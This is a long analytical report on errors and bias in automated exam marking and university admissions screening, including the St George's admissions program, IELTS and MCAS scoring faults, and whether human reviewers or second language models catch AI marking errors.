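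The tribunal took a much more favourable view of the evidence in *DK and RK* (2022), calling it "amply sufficient" to require a response, although the Home Office still had to prove that each person had probably cheated. The Home Office's *Educational Testing Service (ETS): casework instructions* (2026) quote the same ruling's description of the voice recognition process as "clearly and overwhelmingly reliable". They also quote a 2024 ruling that found no evidence of software bugs like those in the Post Office scandal. The tribunal's view clearly changed, though the Home Office was a party to these cases and chose the quotations.

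A process that is reliable overall can still produce a few hundred errors among more than 33,000 accusations. Anyone who was wrongly matched would now find it very hard to prove the mistake. According to the Home Office's instructions, the Court of Appeal held in 2023 that consistent and apparently sincere testimony is not enough on its own.

People who clear their names may get little redress. If a judge finds that someone in the UK did not cheat, they normally get six months' permission to stay, during which they must apply for another visa or leave. Someone abroad gets a free visa application. The litigation has gone on for more than a decade, and the Upper Tribunal has considered a Home Office appeal against a November 2024 decision.

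### AI essay scoring in Massachusetts

Massachusetts uses AI to score the essays in its state school tests, the MCAS. The AI works from examples that people have scored, and people also score 10% of the essays as a check. In 2025, the AI gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, or 0.2%, according to *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com article.

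A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed the problem in mid-July, while reading her students' essays alongside their preliminary scores. The district's assistant superintendent found that the scores for two essays were off by one and two points, and she gave a 6 to a third essay that had scored 0 out of 7. The district told the state education department, whose contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The department said it had resolved the problem by early August, before families would normally receive the full results.

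The department also said that the errors affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but its own total of 1,400 essays works out to almost ten per district. The department blamed a temporary technical issue, so it is unclear whether the AI misjudged the essays or another part of the system lost or changed the scores.

It is also unclear why the human check missed the errors. A random 10% of essays should have included about 140 of the faulty ones. If the checkers looked only at averages, the errors would barely have shown, because even six points on all 140 would shift the average of 75,000 essays by about 0.01 points. The fault may also have occurred after the check. Lowell's assistant superintendent suggested that people might need to score more than 10%, but a bigger sample would not help in either case. Somebody would need to look at each large disagreement between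 human and machine scores, and check the scores that schools receive.

### Human errors at exam boards

Human marking produces wrong results on a similar scale, though they rarely look like a single incident. The IELTS fault changed 0.28% of overall scores, while reviews changed 0.9% of exam grades in England in summer 2022. This comparison understates examiners' errors, because exam boards review only the marks that schools challenge, whereas Cambridge English could check every test for its fault. But the IELTS figure covers only that fault and excludes any mistakes by the examiners who mark the writing and speaking.

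Exam boards have also had failures in the process meant to correct errors. Ofqual's *Regulatory actions against AQA* concerns breaches in AQA's reviews of marking and moderation in 2016, 2017 and 2018. Ofqual proposed a £350,000 fine, and AQA offered schools and colleges £735,750 in compensation.

The size of a fine is a poor guide to the number of wrong results. Cambridge OCR was fined £270,000 over its physics papers after 37 grade changes, while Cambridge English paid £875,000 after giving wrong scores to 62,794 people. Ofqual's *Pearson*, a penalty notice from the same period, records that Pearson agreed to pay £750,000 for being too slow to act on malpractice in its online English test, not for marking errors.

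### Who found the errors

| Case | Main safeguard | How the errors came to light |
|---|---|---|
| IELTS | Automatic error monitoring | Cambridge English fixed the monitoring after two years |
| TOEIC | Two human listeners | The people accused challenged the decisions |
| Massachusetts | Human scoring of 10% of essays | A teacher compared essays with their scores |
| GCSE and A-level marking | Seeding and supervision | Seeds expose some poor marking early, and schools challenge some results later |

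Only Cambridge English found its errors without an outside complaint, and it took two years. The Massachusetts error was found much faster because the state gives schools preliminary scores and time to question them. That is also a routine safeguard, but it depends on a teacher who has both the essay and the score, and enough time to compare them.

IELTS candidates receive only scores, so they could not have seen that the software had marked a particular answer wrongly. They can pay for an enquiry into their result, and Cambridge English refunded anyone who had done so after receiving a wrong score, but any such enquiries evidently did not expose the fault. Candidates notice other kinds of failure at once, without an audit. For example, Wu (2026) reported in *British Council apologizes, adds free IELTS sessions for Chinese candidates* that the British Council cancelled computer-based IELTS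 tests in mainland China in October 2026 because of technical problems.

Complaints are also much more likely to reveal marks that are too low than marks that are too high. The 1,115 people whose overall IELTS scores were too high had no reason to query them.

An exam board could find some of these faults before they affected real candidates by inventing candidates whose correct scores it knows. After every change, it would send their answers through the whole live system and compare the resulting scores with the correct ones. A set of perfect answers to the IELTS gap-filling questions might have exposed the jumbled answer key in 2023, though the accent fault would have shown up only if the answers had included an umlaut. Essays have no single correct score, but a board could use essays that several examiners have already marked, and it would easily notice if a 6 came back as a 0.

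## Screening university applicants by software

Invented applicants can expose unfair admissions software. In November 1986 Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, passed an office where an administrator, William Evans, was entering application forms into a computer. Collier (2020), in *A racist episode*, recalls asking Evans to describe one applicant as male and Caucasian. The score was 19. When Evans changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37. High scores counted against applicants, and Evans said the school would interview the first applicant and reject the second.

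The program made the same choices as the school's selectors, as its designer had intended, so its code was not at fault.

### A program built to agree with the selectors

Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean, helped to select applicants and found it slow. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, he began writing the program in the 1970s, after studying how he and his colleagues decided whom to interview. He hoped to save time and remove inconsistencies between selectors. *A Blot on the Profession*, a BMJ editorial (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), explains that he kept modifying the program until, by 1979, its scores had a correlation of 90% to 95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial selection. About three-quarters of applicants were rejected at this stage, and about 70% of those interviewed received an offer.

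The application form did not ask about race, so the school deduced it from applicants' surnames and places of birth. The Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced the race relations laws, investigated the program and published its findings in 1988. According to IEEE Spectrum, the commission found that the program deducted 15 points for a non-European name and an average of three points for being a woman. These penalties total 18 points, the same as the gap between the two scores on Evans's screen.

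The selectors also discriminated, so a version of the program without the penalties would have matched their choices less well. Each time Franglen improved the match, he might therefore have made the program more discriminatory.

The program may have denied interviews to as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year because of their sex or race. This harm was serious, because about 42 of them would have received an offer each year if they had done as well at interview as everyone else. Even so, a comparison with a fair panel might not have looked alarming. If 60 other people took those interviews, the program made the wrong decision about 120 applicants, or 6%, and a perfectly fair panel would have agreed with it 94% of the time.

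Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". That may be true of the total amount of bias, but copying it into software could still change who suffered from it. Suppose half the selectors had penalised applicants with non-European names by 30 points and the other half had not penalised them at all. A program that copied the selectors' average would penalise all of these applicants by 15 points, including the half who would previously have had a fair reading.

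### How the discrimination came to light

Several people at St George's could have stopped the program earlier. Collier writes that a senior committee reviewed it and saw nothing wrong before the school formally adopted it. Evans raised concerns in 1984, but his manager told him to keep the matter confidential, partly in case Collier heard about it. When Collier confronted Franglen in 1986 and called the program illegal, Franglen replied that "it used to be worse".

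Collier and a colleague, the psychiatrist Aggrey Burke, reported the school to the commission, and many of Collier's colleagues then ostracised him. IEEE Spectrum gives a different account, in which the two lecturers heard of an internal review of the program. Collier's account is first-hand, but he wrote it 34 years later. Applicants had no part in the discovery, since a rejected applicant could not see their score or what it would have been with a different name.

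The commission found the school guilty of discrimination but did not serve it with a formal notice. Hansard's *St George's Medical School* records a minister's statement that the school accepted the findings and had revised its admissions procedures. The school tried to contact people who might have suffered, and offered places to three applicants it had turned down. If the estimate of 60 a year holds for all four years the program was in use, about 240 applicants were refused interviews.

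The commission's main criticism of the staff was that many did not know what was in the program, and those who did know failed to report it. It recommended that everyone involved in selection find out what any such program contains, and that no one be solely responsible for any stage. It also wanted application forms to ask about racial origin. Without that information, a school cannot tell whether it is rejecting one racial group more often than another.

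St George's was probably not the worst offender. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School, where no such program had come to light. Research published in 1995 found that applicants from ethnic minorities still did significantly worse at 12 of the 28 British medical schools, and that a European surname predicted success better than ethnic origin did. People made those decisions, and bias is harder to test for in people than in software.

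### What UK universities use now

Nobody publishes a count of the UK universities that use software to screen applicants. The best public record is the universities' privacy notices, which describe how they use applicants' personal data, but some notices are much more detailed than others.

Nottingham Trent University uses an AI tool to interview some international applicants and score their answers, according to its *Admissions privacy notice*, updated in June 2026. These applicants have met the conditions of their offer and need a Confirmation of Acceptance for Studies from the university to apply for a student visa. Before they receive it, they must take a "credibility interview" on an enrolment platform called Enroly. Admissions staff review the score alongside other information, and the university rules out decisions based solely on automated processing.

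This interview is part of the university's duties as a visa sponsor and is separate from the academic decision, but an applicant who fails it can still lose the place. The university has reason to be cautious, because it can lose its licence to sponsor students if the Home Office refuses too many of its applicants. If it wrongly turns down a genuine student, it loses a fee, while the student loses the place and perhaps a year. The notice gives no error rate for the tool. Since everyone who takes the interview comes from abroad, the university would need to check that the tool does not give lower scores for particular accents or for hesitant English.

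Other universities say they do not make automated decisions. UWE Bristol's *Admissions privacy notice* rules out using applicants' data for automated decision-making or profiling. University College Birmingham's *Student privacy notice* says the university will never make a decision about a student without human intervention. Birmingham City University's *Privacy Notice*, which covers both applicants and students, is much vaguer. It allows AI wherever the university has assessed it as safe and appropriate, but does not specify any use in admissions.

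The University of Greenwich's *Automated decision making and profiling* lists the university's automated decisions. The system automatically rejects applicants without a PhD for academic jobs that require one, though they can ask for a person to review the decision. For student applicants, the list includes only the withdrawal of those who do not complete registration. The university warns them first and gives them a chance to reply. It lists no automatic offers or rejections of student applicants. The University of Edinburgh's *Right to object to automated processing* mentions a program that rejects an applicant with no human involved, but only as a hypothetical example of when someone could object.

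These notices allow more use of software than readers might expect. A university could have a program rank every applicant, ask staff to approve the list, and truthfully state that it makes no automated decisions. Nottingham Trent uses an AI score and still denies making solely automated decisions. UWE Bristol's promise is stronger, because profiling normally includes using personal data to score or rank people. How much staff approval protects an applicant depends on how carefully staff check the score.

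### Rules, recordings and personal statements

Much admissions work needs no AI. When A-level results arrive in August, a simple program can compare each applicant's grades with the conditions of their offer. A university could also make offers by rule, for example to everyone predicted ABB or better with a B in maths. Software also matches applicants with vacancies. UCAS's Clearing Plus suggests courses to people without a place, and Nottingham Trent University names it as one source of applicants' data.

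An automatic offer is much less risky than an automatic rejection. If the rule only accepts people who meet the published requirements, a mistake will usually be in the applicant's favour. A rule that rejects everyone else would also reject applicants whose grades fell during an illness or who qualify for a contextual offer. Universities UK's code of practice asks universities to assess applicants as individuals and give them all an equal opportunity to provide relevant information. A university could follow this by letting software make the straightforward offers and sending all other applications to staff.

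Recorded interviews can involve very little automation. Some courses ask applicants to record answers to set questions online, and staff watch the recordings later. The software saves staff from arranging appointments but does not assess applicants, unlike a tool that scores the answers. If a university tells applicants only that it uses "online interviews", they cannot tell whether software will score their answers.

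Nottingham Trent collects passports and financial documents through Enroly, but its notice does not mention any automatic scoring of them. UCAS runs personal statements through software that looks for text copied from other statements. UCAS staff review those with a high level of similarity and alert the universities, which decide what to do. A person can check a match fairly easily by putting the two passages side by side.

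Detecting AI-written text is much less reliable than detecting copied text, because there is no original to compare it with. In 2023, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford University tested seven detectors on 91 essays by people taking the TOEFL English test. On average, the detectors labelled 61% of these essays as AI-written, although they correctly classified nearly all of a set of essays by American school pupils as human-written. Detectors have changed since then, but a university would need good evidence of improvement before using one to reject anybody, especially an applicant writing in a second language.

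### What sellers of recruitment software claim

Companies make bolder claims about tools for recruiting students from abroad. Times Higher Education's *‘No humans, no hassle’ but does AI for overseas admissions work?* (2025) reports that INSELECT, a fully automated platform, promises to help any university "select students like Harvard and Oxford". INTO University Partnerships, which recruits for universities in the UK, the US and Australia, claims to cut application processing from weeks to hours. Neither claim comes with evidence that students chosen this way do well.

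INTO's technology chief, Andy Fawcett, says its system does not use generative AI. The system uses large datasets to identify the applicants who are most likely to enrol or who may need more support. Predicting enrolment helps a university fill its places, but it is a poor guide to who deserves one, since the applicants most likely to enrol may be those with no better offer. Using such a prediction to decide whose application to read first would be hard to reconcile with the Universities UK code, under which applicants' interests come before the university's own.

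Other tools in the article only advise applicants or answer their questions. ApplyBoard's assistant, Abbie, talks to people about universities and how to apply. Edysor, a consultancy in India, offers artificial voices that can handle thousands of calls at once. Thomas Lancaster, a computing academic at Imperial College London, warns that students might accept a place because the software gave them false information about the university.

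Applicants' use of automation may cancel out some of the time that universities save. Students can use AI to write applications, and one Indian company, iSchoolConnect, lets them apply to several universities at once from a list of more than 300,000 courses. Cato Rolea of Ecctis, a UK firm that evaluates overseas qualifications, told Times Higher Education that this can overwhelm staff with applications, many of them "nonsensical". Universities then have more reason to buy screening software, but Rolea expects poor results if AI checks the work of other AI without human involvement.

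### Speed and a single standard

The practical case for screening is strongest where a university receives far more applications than its staff can read properly. Virginia Tech, a large public university in the US, used to have two people score each short essay in an application. For the 2025–26 admissions round, it replaced one of these readers with AI. A second person reads the essay only if the two scores differ by more than two points on a 12-point scale.

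University officials told the Associated Press that the software can score about 250,000 essays in under an hour, saving at least 8,000 hours. That saving is plausible, because a person takes about two minutes per essay, or about 8,300 hours for all 250,000. A person still reads every essay, which makes the design much safer than letting software reject applicants alone. But a small, consistent penalty for some applicants would rarely push the person's and the software's scores more than two points apart. The time saved also doesn't show that the university now chooses better students.

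Supporters of software expect better decisions as well as faster ones. *Algorithms in college admissions could make discrimination worse* (Frauenfelder, 2025) quotes the Harvard economist Roland Fryer, who believes algorithms could choose students "far better than any committee". Fryer complains that American committees rely on gut instinct and on whether an applicant's parents attended the university. UK admissions depend more on exam results, so software has less to improve, but selectors who read personal statements or conduct interviews also use their instincts.

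The Universities UK code gives this argument some support. It recommends using quantifiable measures "where possible", provided that they have already been shown to predict success at university. A program can apply such a measure to every application in the same way. Showing that the measure predicts success is harder, and a vendor that has tested only its product's speed has not done so.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, disputes that AI is good enough at choosing students, and told Times Higher Education that it often shows sexist and racist tendencies. She also argues that a university cannot outsource its moral responsibility for fair admissions to a machine. Better software could overcome her objection about accuracy, but not the one about responsibility. A university could, however, accept responsibility for a program's decisions, as St George's eventually had to.

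### Teachers' predictions as a human baseline

UK admissions already rely on teachers' predicted grades, which are often wrong. In a 2011 study for the government, Nick Everett and Joanna Papageorgiou found that about 52% of individual A-level predictions for 2009 were correct, 42% were too high and 7% were too low.

Predictions for a student's whole set of grades are right much less often. In a 2016 report commissioned by the University and College Union, the economist Gill Wyness compared applicants' predicted and actual points across their best three A levels. Only 16% got the points their teachers had predicted, while 75% did worse and 9% did better. The 16% is about what one would expect from the earlier figures. If each of three predictions has a 52% chance of being right and the errors are independent, all three will be right about 14% of the time (0.52³), and a few more totals will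 match because a high prediction cancels out a low one.

Overprediction is common but does less damage than might be expected, because most offers depend on the real grades. Underprediction is harder to put right. A student predicted BBB who gets AAB may never have applied to a course that asks for AAB, or may have been rejected months earlier. Clearing gives them another chance, but only on courses that still have vacancies. Wyness found that among applicants who achieved AAB or better, teachers had underpredicted 24% of those from low-income backgrounds and 20% of those from high-income backgrounds.

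Software can predict A-level results a little better than teachers can. In 2020, Jake Anders, Catherine Dilnot, Lindsey Macmillan and Wyness used students' GCSE results to predict their best three A levels. Even with machine learning, they predicted the right results for only about one student in four. This is a respectable result, because their programs had no data on students' progress since GCSEs, which teachers see every week. It also suggests that much of the uncertainty would remain whoever made the forecast, since A-level grades depend on work students have not yet done, the questions that come up and who marks the papers.

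A screening program that uses predicted grades inherits their errors. Even if it applies a rule of ABB or better consistently, it might reject a student whose teachers were too cautious and accept an equally able one from a more optimistic school.

### Learning from past admissions

Modern software can repeat the St George's mistake without anyone writing a rule about names. If past selectors preferred applicants from certain schools, a program trained on their decisions may do the same. Deleting race and sex from the data is not enough to prevent discrimination, because names, postcodes, schools and hobbies can indicate them, as surnames did at St George's.

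For several years from 2013, the computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a machine-learning system called GRADE to help choose PhD students. The system learned from earlier admissions and estimated how likely the committee was to accept each new applicant. Its developers, Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen, reported in 2014 that it had cut the time spent reviewing applications by at least 74%. Staff could focus mostly on borderline applicants, and the AI Incident Database's *Automated admissions screening systems* notes that low-scoring applicants reportedly received less review.

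According to Inside Higher Ed, few people had heard of the system before the department announced that it had stopped using it. Yasmeen Musthafa, a PhD student in California who had raised the alarm, objected that people were "encoding their own biases into these algorithms". The St George's case shows that this can happen, but proving that it happened in Texas would require checking whether GRADE gave lower scores to equally good applicants from particular groups.

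GRADE's more basic limitation was that it predicted the committee's decisions rather than who would become a good researcher. If the committee had been overlooking a certain kind of talented applicant, GRADE could have made the mistake harder to spot over time. Applicants with low scores get less attention, so fewer get in, and the next version of the software learns from their rejections.

Universities could train software on how students did after they arrived, instead of on who got in. They hold plenty of data on degree results and dropouts, but only for the people they admitted.

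### Nobody sees how rejected applicants would have done

Suppose a course has 1,000 applicants and 200 places. Software picks the 200, and 180 of them go on to complete their degrees. The university cannot judge the software from this 90% completion rate alone, because it would also need to know how many of the other 800 would have completed.

| | Software that picks well | Software that hardly helps |
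|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants who complete | 180 of 200 (90%) | 180 of 200 (90%) |
| Rejected applicants who would have completed | 320 of 800 (40%) | 696 of 800 (87%) |
| Completion rate the university can observe | 90% | 90% |

A university's own records can look exactly the same whether its screening software is very good at finding students who will finish their degrees or barely better than choosing applicants at random.

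Automated marking is easier to check than automated screening of applicants. If software gives an exam script a low mark, the board still has the script and can ask an examiner to mark it again. A university can't find out how an applicant it rejected would have done on the course.

The missing results can also make software's predictions wrong. Suppose an architecture course accepts applicants with AAA if their portfolios are ordinary, but accepts those with BBB only if their portfolios are outstanding. Both groups might end up with an average degree mark of 64. A program trained only on A-level grades and degree marks would then give the grades no weight. It might recommend applicants with BBB and ordinary portfolios, who would have averaged perhaps 56. Selectors had always rejected such applicants, so the data contain no examples to correct the mistake.

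The same gap can make a good screening tool look weak. For example, a test score might have a correlation of 0.6 with later degree marks across all applicants. If the university admits the top 20% on the test, and both scores and marks follow a bell curve, the correlation among admitted students will be only about 0.33, because their scores differ much less. Critics could wrongly conclude that the test barely works. Neither a high completion rate nor a low correlation among current students is therefore enough to judge a tool.

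People who select applicants have the same problem. An admissions tutor who has never accepted anyone with BBB has no experience of how such students do, and a successful year group may convince the tutor that the policy is right. Software makes things worse in one way, because a single program sold to many universities could reject the same people everywhere. A hundred tutors with different habits will between them admit a wide range of applicants, some of whom will surprise other tutors.

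### How a UK university could find out

There is hardly any UK evidence on whether students chosen with the help of software do better or worse than those chosen by people. The Universities UK code asks universities to monitor how their admissions policies relate to students' continuation, attainment and progression. This monitoring would reveal a program that admitted many students who then dropped out, but it covers only the applicants who got in.

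A university could test the software's cut-off by reserving some places for applicants just below it and choosing among them at random. If they did as well as those just above it, the cut-off would be too strict. A single course could not settle this quickly, because if 40 out of 50 such students completed, the true completion rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 69% to 91%. Some people would object to a lottery for university places, although applicants this close to the cut-off may differ by less than the error in their scores.

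A less controversial test would leave all the decisions to staff. The software would score every application, but nobody involved in admissions would see the scores. Suppose the university admits 2,000 students and the software would have rejected 300 of them. If 90% of those 300 complete their degrees, the same rate as everyone else, the software would have turned away 270 successful students without improving the university's completion rate. If only 60% complete, the software has detected a risk of non-completion that staff missed.

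This test also requires results for applicants whom the staff rejected but the software would have accepted. Many of them will have gone to other universities, so national records could show how they did, after allowing for differences between courses. The *Privacy notice* (2024) for Grading and Admissions Data for England describes a project that already provides some of the necessary data. It gives accredited researchers access to data on GCSEs and A levels awarded from 2017 to 2022, partly so they can study the implications for admissions. Researchers would have to link such records to the software's scores and to degree results. They would still not know how applicants who did not go to university would have done.

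Checking for discrimination would be much quicker, because it does not depend on degree results. Before the software scored any real applicants, a university could repeat Collier's test on thousands of applications, changing only the name, sex or school each time. If the score changed, the university would have to justify the difference or remove it. The test would miss subtler signs of background, such as the way someone writes, but it would have detected the discrimination by the program at St George's in 1979.

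## Do human reviewers catch software's errors?

Nearly everyone who wants software in marking or admissions promises that a person will check its output. Ofqual requires human judgement, hybrid marking designs all keep a role for examiners, and universities mention human involvement in their privacy notices. But a check only helps if the reviewer notices the software's mistakes. In the TOEIC case, the listeners doubted many of the software's matches, but nobody measured how many wrong matches they confirmed.

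Software can bias a reviewer in two related ways. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what software proposes. Anchoring is the tendency to shift an estimate towards a number one has seen, whoever produced it. An examiner who would have given an essay 14 out of 20, but gives it 12 after seeing the software's 10, has anchored on the 10. If a colleague's 10 would have moved them less, they also have automation bias. Hiding the mark's source would prevent automation bias, but the examiner could still anchor on the mark unless that was hidden too. Some people make the opposite mistake and reject good advice because it comes from a computer, which psychologists call algorithm aversion.

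### Greek teachers and a deliberately wrong mark

The largest relevant experiment, reported in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), involved 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work in their own subject with a mark of 5 out of 10. Half the teachers saw work that deserved 8, and the other half saw work that deserved 2. The researchers attributed the 5 at random to either a colleague or an AI system. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct, so teachers could work out the right mark by counting. They then gave their own mark.

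| Proposed mark | Average distance from the right mark, "colleague" label | Average distance from the right mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| 5, but the work deserved 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| 5, but the work deserved 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Every proposed mark was three points out, and teachers corrected on average only about half of that error when the mark was too harsh and less when it was too generous. An average remaining error of 1.5 points could mean that every teacher moved halfway to the right mark, or that half gave the right mark and half kept the proposed 5.

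Teachers were more willing to leave a harsh mark unchanged when they thought it came from AI. Goulas and colleagues estimate this effect at 22% after adjusting for subject, county and teacher characteristics such as age, experience and usual generosity. The unadjusted averages differ by 14%, and the plausible range for the adjusted difference is 0.1 to 0.5 points. The AI label made no clear difference for generous marks, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks.

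On average, the teachers were unwilling to let AI grade and rated it as less able than a human colleague. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that "distrust didn't make them more vigilant". The researchers suggest that harshness made the AI look competent. This explanation is the weakest part of the study, because teachers rated the marker only after giving their own mark, and they rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when both were harsh. The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology, but the differences between groups are uncertain.

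The experiment had no group that marked the work without seeing a proposed mark, so it measures the effect of the AI label well but not the whole effect of anchoring. It was also a survey about a single piece of work, with nothing at stake for a real student. Real reviewers would have more reason to take care, but less time and no checklist. The finding about harsh marks matters for university coursework because language models tend to mark the best essays too low, and a reviewer who defers to harsh marks would leave those errors in place.

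Two registered trials include the missing comparison between teachers who mark with AI and teachers who mark without it. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025), in *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading*, plan to give some teachers no AI input, some a suggested grade, and some the same grade with an explanation. In *Teacher Biases and AI*, a third of teachers are to mark a handwritten script unaided, a third with an ordinary chatbot, and a third with an assistant designed to be either fair or harsh. Both registry entries describe plans, so the effect of a suggested mark on these teachers is still unknown.

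### When seeing the software's mark helps

An earlier experiment had a more encouraging result. *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024) reports that expert markers achieved an average QWK of 0.71 on their own and 0.77 when they could see a language model's scores and explanations. The combined result was also higher than the 0.73 the model achieved alone.

This is compatible with anchoring. If an examiner always averages their own mark with the software's, accuracy improves on most essays, provided their errors are unrelated. But if the software is 20 marks out on an essay that the examiner would have marked correctly, the final mark is still 10 marks out. A higher QWK is therefore poor evidence that reviewers will correct the software's worst errors.

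The results for inexperienced markers suggest that it matters who does the reviewing. With the software's help they reached 0.66, which was not statistically significantly different from the result for unaided experts. But the software alone reached 0.73, so on those essays a university would have got better marks by using the software's marks without the novices' review.

The evidence on time savings is less encouraging than the evidence on accuracy. Times Higher Education reported from Jisc's trial that human oversight might not save academics time in the long run.

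### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Governments have used human review to justify algorithms in courts, welfare offices and child protection. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 documents that require or recommend such review, including 23 laws and bills. Green argues that most research finds people unable to provide the oversight these policies call for. He also argues that requiring a reviewer who cannot catch the errors makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable and shifts the blame to a junior official when it goes wrong.

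A marking rule could have the same effect. *Using AI with confidence* tells assessors to review every submission in full and leaves them fully accountable for the marks. A college could adopt poor software, give its assessors two minutes per assignment and still cite the guidance. The assessors would be responsible for errors they had no time to find.

Green would let agencies use algorithms and keep people involved in decisions, but an agency would first have to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that the proposed human check works. The public could examine this case, which would have to pass a democratic review before the agency could use the algorithm. If exam boards followed the same approach, they would have to measure how many wrong marks their reviewers catch before relying on those reviewers.

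There is evidence that officials can oversee algorithms. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff on a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff used a risk score to help decide which reports to investigate, and a technical fault had made some of the scores wrong. They were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overruling it could require a supervisor's approval. They had heard the caller's account, which the tool did not use, so they had independent grounds for doubting the score.

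Marking is easier to review than many of Green's examples. An examiner can check a mark by reading the script, whereas a judge cannot check a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, so Green's conclusion does not automatically apply to marking. But the Greek teachers had both the work and a checklist and still left much of the error uncorrected, so having the evidence is not enough if the reviewer starts from the software's mark.

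Green's own remedy would also take time and money, and a board could turn the written justification into another formality. A published figure for how many planted errors the reviewers had found would be harder to treat that way.

### What checking 5% of scripts repairs

Suppose software marks 100,000 scripts and gets 3% of them seriously wrong. The number of errors that human review repairs is:

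Errors repaired = serious errors × share of them that reviewers see × share of those that reviewers correct

A random check of 5% of scripts would include about 150 of the 3,000 errors. If reviewers can see the software's marks and correct half of those errors, they fix about 75, leaving about 2,925 students with a seriously wrong mark. Even perfect reviewers would correct only about 150, because most of the errors are in scripts they never check.

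The 3% figure is invented, and real error rates vary with the task. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), independent reviewers judged 10.67% of 3,851 AI evaluations incorrect. That figure includes faulty feedback as well as wrong marks, and more than 90% of the AI's marks were within a point of the reviewer's. Since the reviewers were checking the AI's output, they may have missed some errors. The software penalised valid methods that the mark scheme did not list and was too generous to answers that followed the expected steps but contained bad reasoning. A hurried reviewer could easily miss the bad reasoning too.

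In blind second marking, the reviewer marks the script without seeing the software's mark, and someone then compares the two. Suppose that each serious error by the software is 15 marks out of 100, and that the software is typically 3.5 marks out on all other scripts. Assume also that examiners are typically 3.5 marks out on every script, and that their errors are unrelated to the software's. If a gap of more than 10 marks leads to another reading, blind marking of the same 5,000 scripts would expose about 139 of the 150 serious errors. It would also send about 210 scripts without a serious error for another reading.

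A random sample is more useful for measuring errors than for repairing them. Blind markers who found 139 errors in 5,000 scripts would put the software's error rate at 2.8%, close to the true rate of 3%. Reviewers who could see the software's marks and noticed only half of the errors would report 1.5%. The board would then conclude that its software made half as many errors as it did, and might decide to check fewer scripts next year.

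To repair most of the errors, the board needs a way to find the wrongly marked scripts. It could have an independent marker mark all 100,000 and send a script to an examiner whenever the two marks differ by more than 10. The table assumes that this marker is as accurate as the examiners, that each reading takes ten minutes, and that the last person to read a script settles the mark correctly. In the last two rows, the independent marker is replaced by a second language model that shares, on average, 60% of the first model's error on each script.

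| Check | Readings by reviewers | Hours | Serious errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random 5%, software's mark visible | 5,000 | 830 | 75 |
| Random 5%, marked blind | 5,350 | 890 | 139 |
| Gap of more than 10 marks from an independent marker | 7,000 | 1,160 | 2,770 |
| Gap of more than 10 marks from a similar language model | 370 | 60 | 230 |
| Gap of more than 5 marks from a similar language model | 12,600 | 2,100 | 1,920 |

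An independent marker makes the reviewers' time far more productive, but the table leaves out that marker's own work. A human marker would need another 16,700 hours to mark every script. GCSE boards already pay examiners to do this, so adding software would cost them relatively little. A university that didn't want to mark every essay by hand would need a second program that made different mistakes from the first.

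Disagreement between software and human markers can be too common to be a useful sign of error. *When LLMs Help* (2026) found substantial disagreement between a language model and teaching assistants marking mathematical proofs. A university might have to re-mark much of the work on a course like that if it checked every disagreement.

### Why a second language model is a weak check

Using a second language model to check the first would cost little, but it would find errors only where the two disagree. If the first model marks an essay 15 marks too low, a marker whose errors are independent will on average give the right mark, leaving a gap of 15. A second model that shares 60% of the error will be about 9 marks too low, leaving a gap of only 6, which is too small to prompt anyone to reread the essay.

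This is why the fourth check in the table repairs only 230 errors. It also sends so few scripts for review that the board might think there was little wrong. Lowering the limit to 5 marks finds many more errors, but reviewers must then read about 10,700 scripts with no serious error. They do nearly twice as much work as with an independent marker and still repair fewer errors.

The 60% figure is only an illustration, but the models that marked psychology assignments at three universities often made the same mistakes, including marking the best essays too low, so two models could easily both give a first-class essay an upper second.

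Running one model several times does not provide an independent check either. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models that score essays, found that averaging repeated runs made scores more stable but no more accurate. It also found that two models could agree equally well with human rankings but differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. If a board sent essays for review whenever two such models differed by more than a fixed amount, it would review almost all of them, so it would first have to adjust the models for harshness. The audit found that 30 to 100 human-marked essays were enough to remove most of the error that such an adjustment can correct.

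The second model should not be given the first one's mark. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested models that graded answers from 0 to 5. The researchers added a random score, always below the pass mark of 4, and presented it as a genuine earlier mark. They concluded that such scores compromise a model's independence, so if the second model is given the first one's mark, a single mistake could look like agreement between them.

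### What effective review requires, and what it costs

The most important condition is that reviewers record their own mark before they see the software's. Williamson notes that marking in parallel "avoids anchoring", and it also removes any reason to defer to AI. The system should save the first mark so that the reviewer cannot quietly change it later. If approving a visible mark takes two minutes and marking from scratch takes ten, parallel marking adds about 670 hours for 5,000 scripts and 13,300 hours for all 100,000. A board that wants to save time can therefore use it only for a sample or for scripts that another check has flagged.

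Reviewers also need enough time to read. Someone with 200 scripts needs about 33 hours at ten minutes each. If the board allows seven hours, they can only skim, even if its policy calls for careful human judgement. Paying by the hour instead of by the script would remove one incentive to rush. The 7,000 readings in the table would occupy 17 people full-time for two weeks, and a board would have to find them in the busiest part of the summer.

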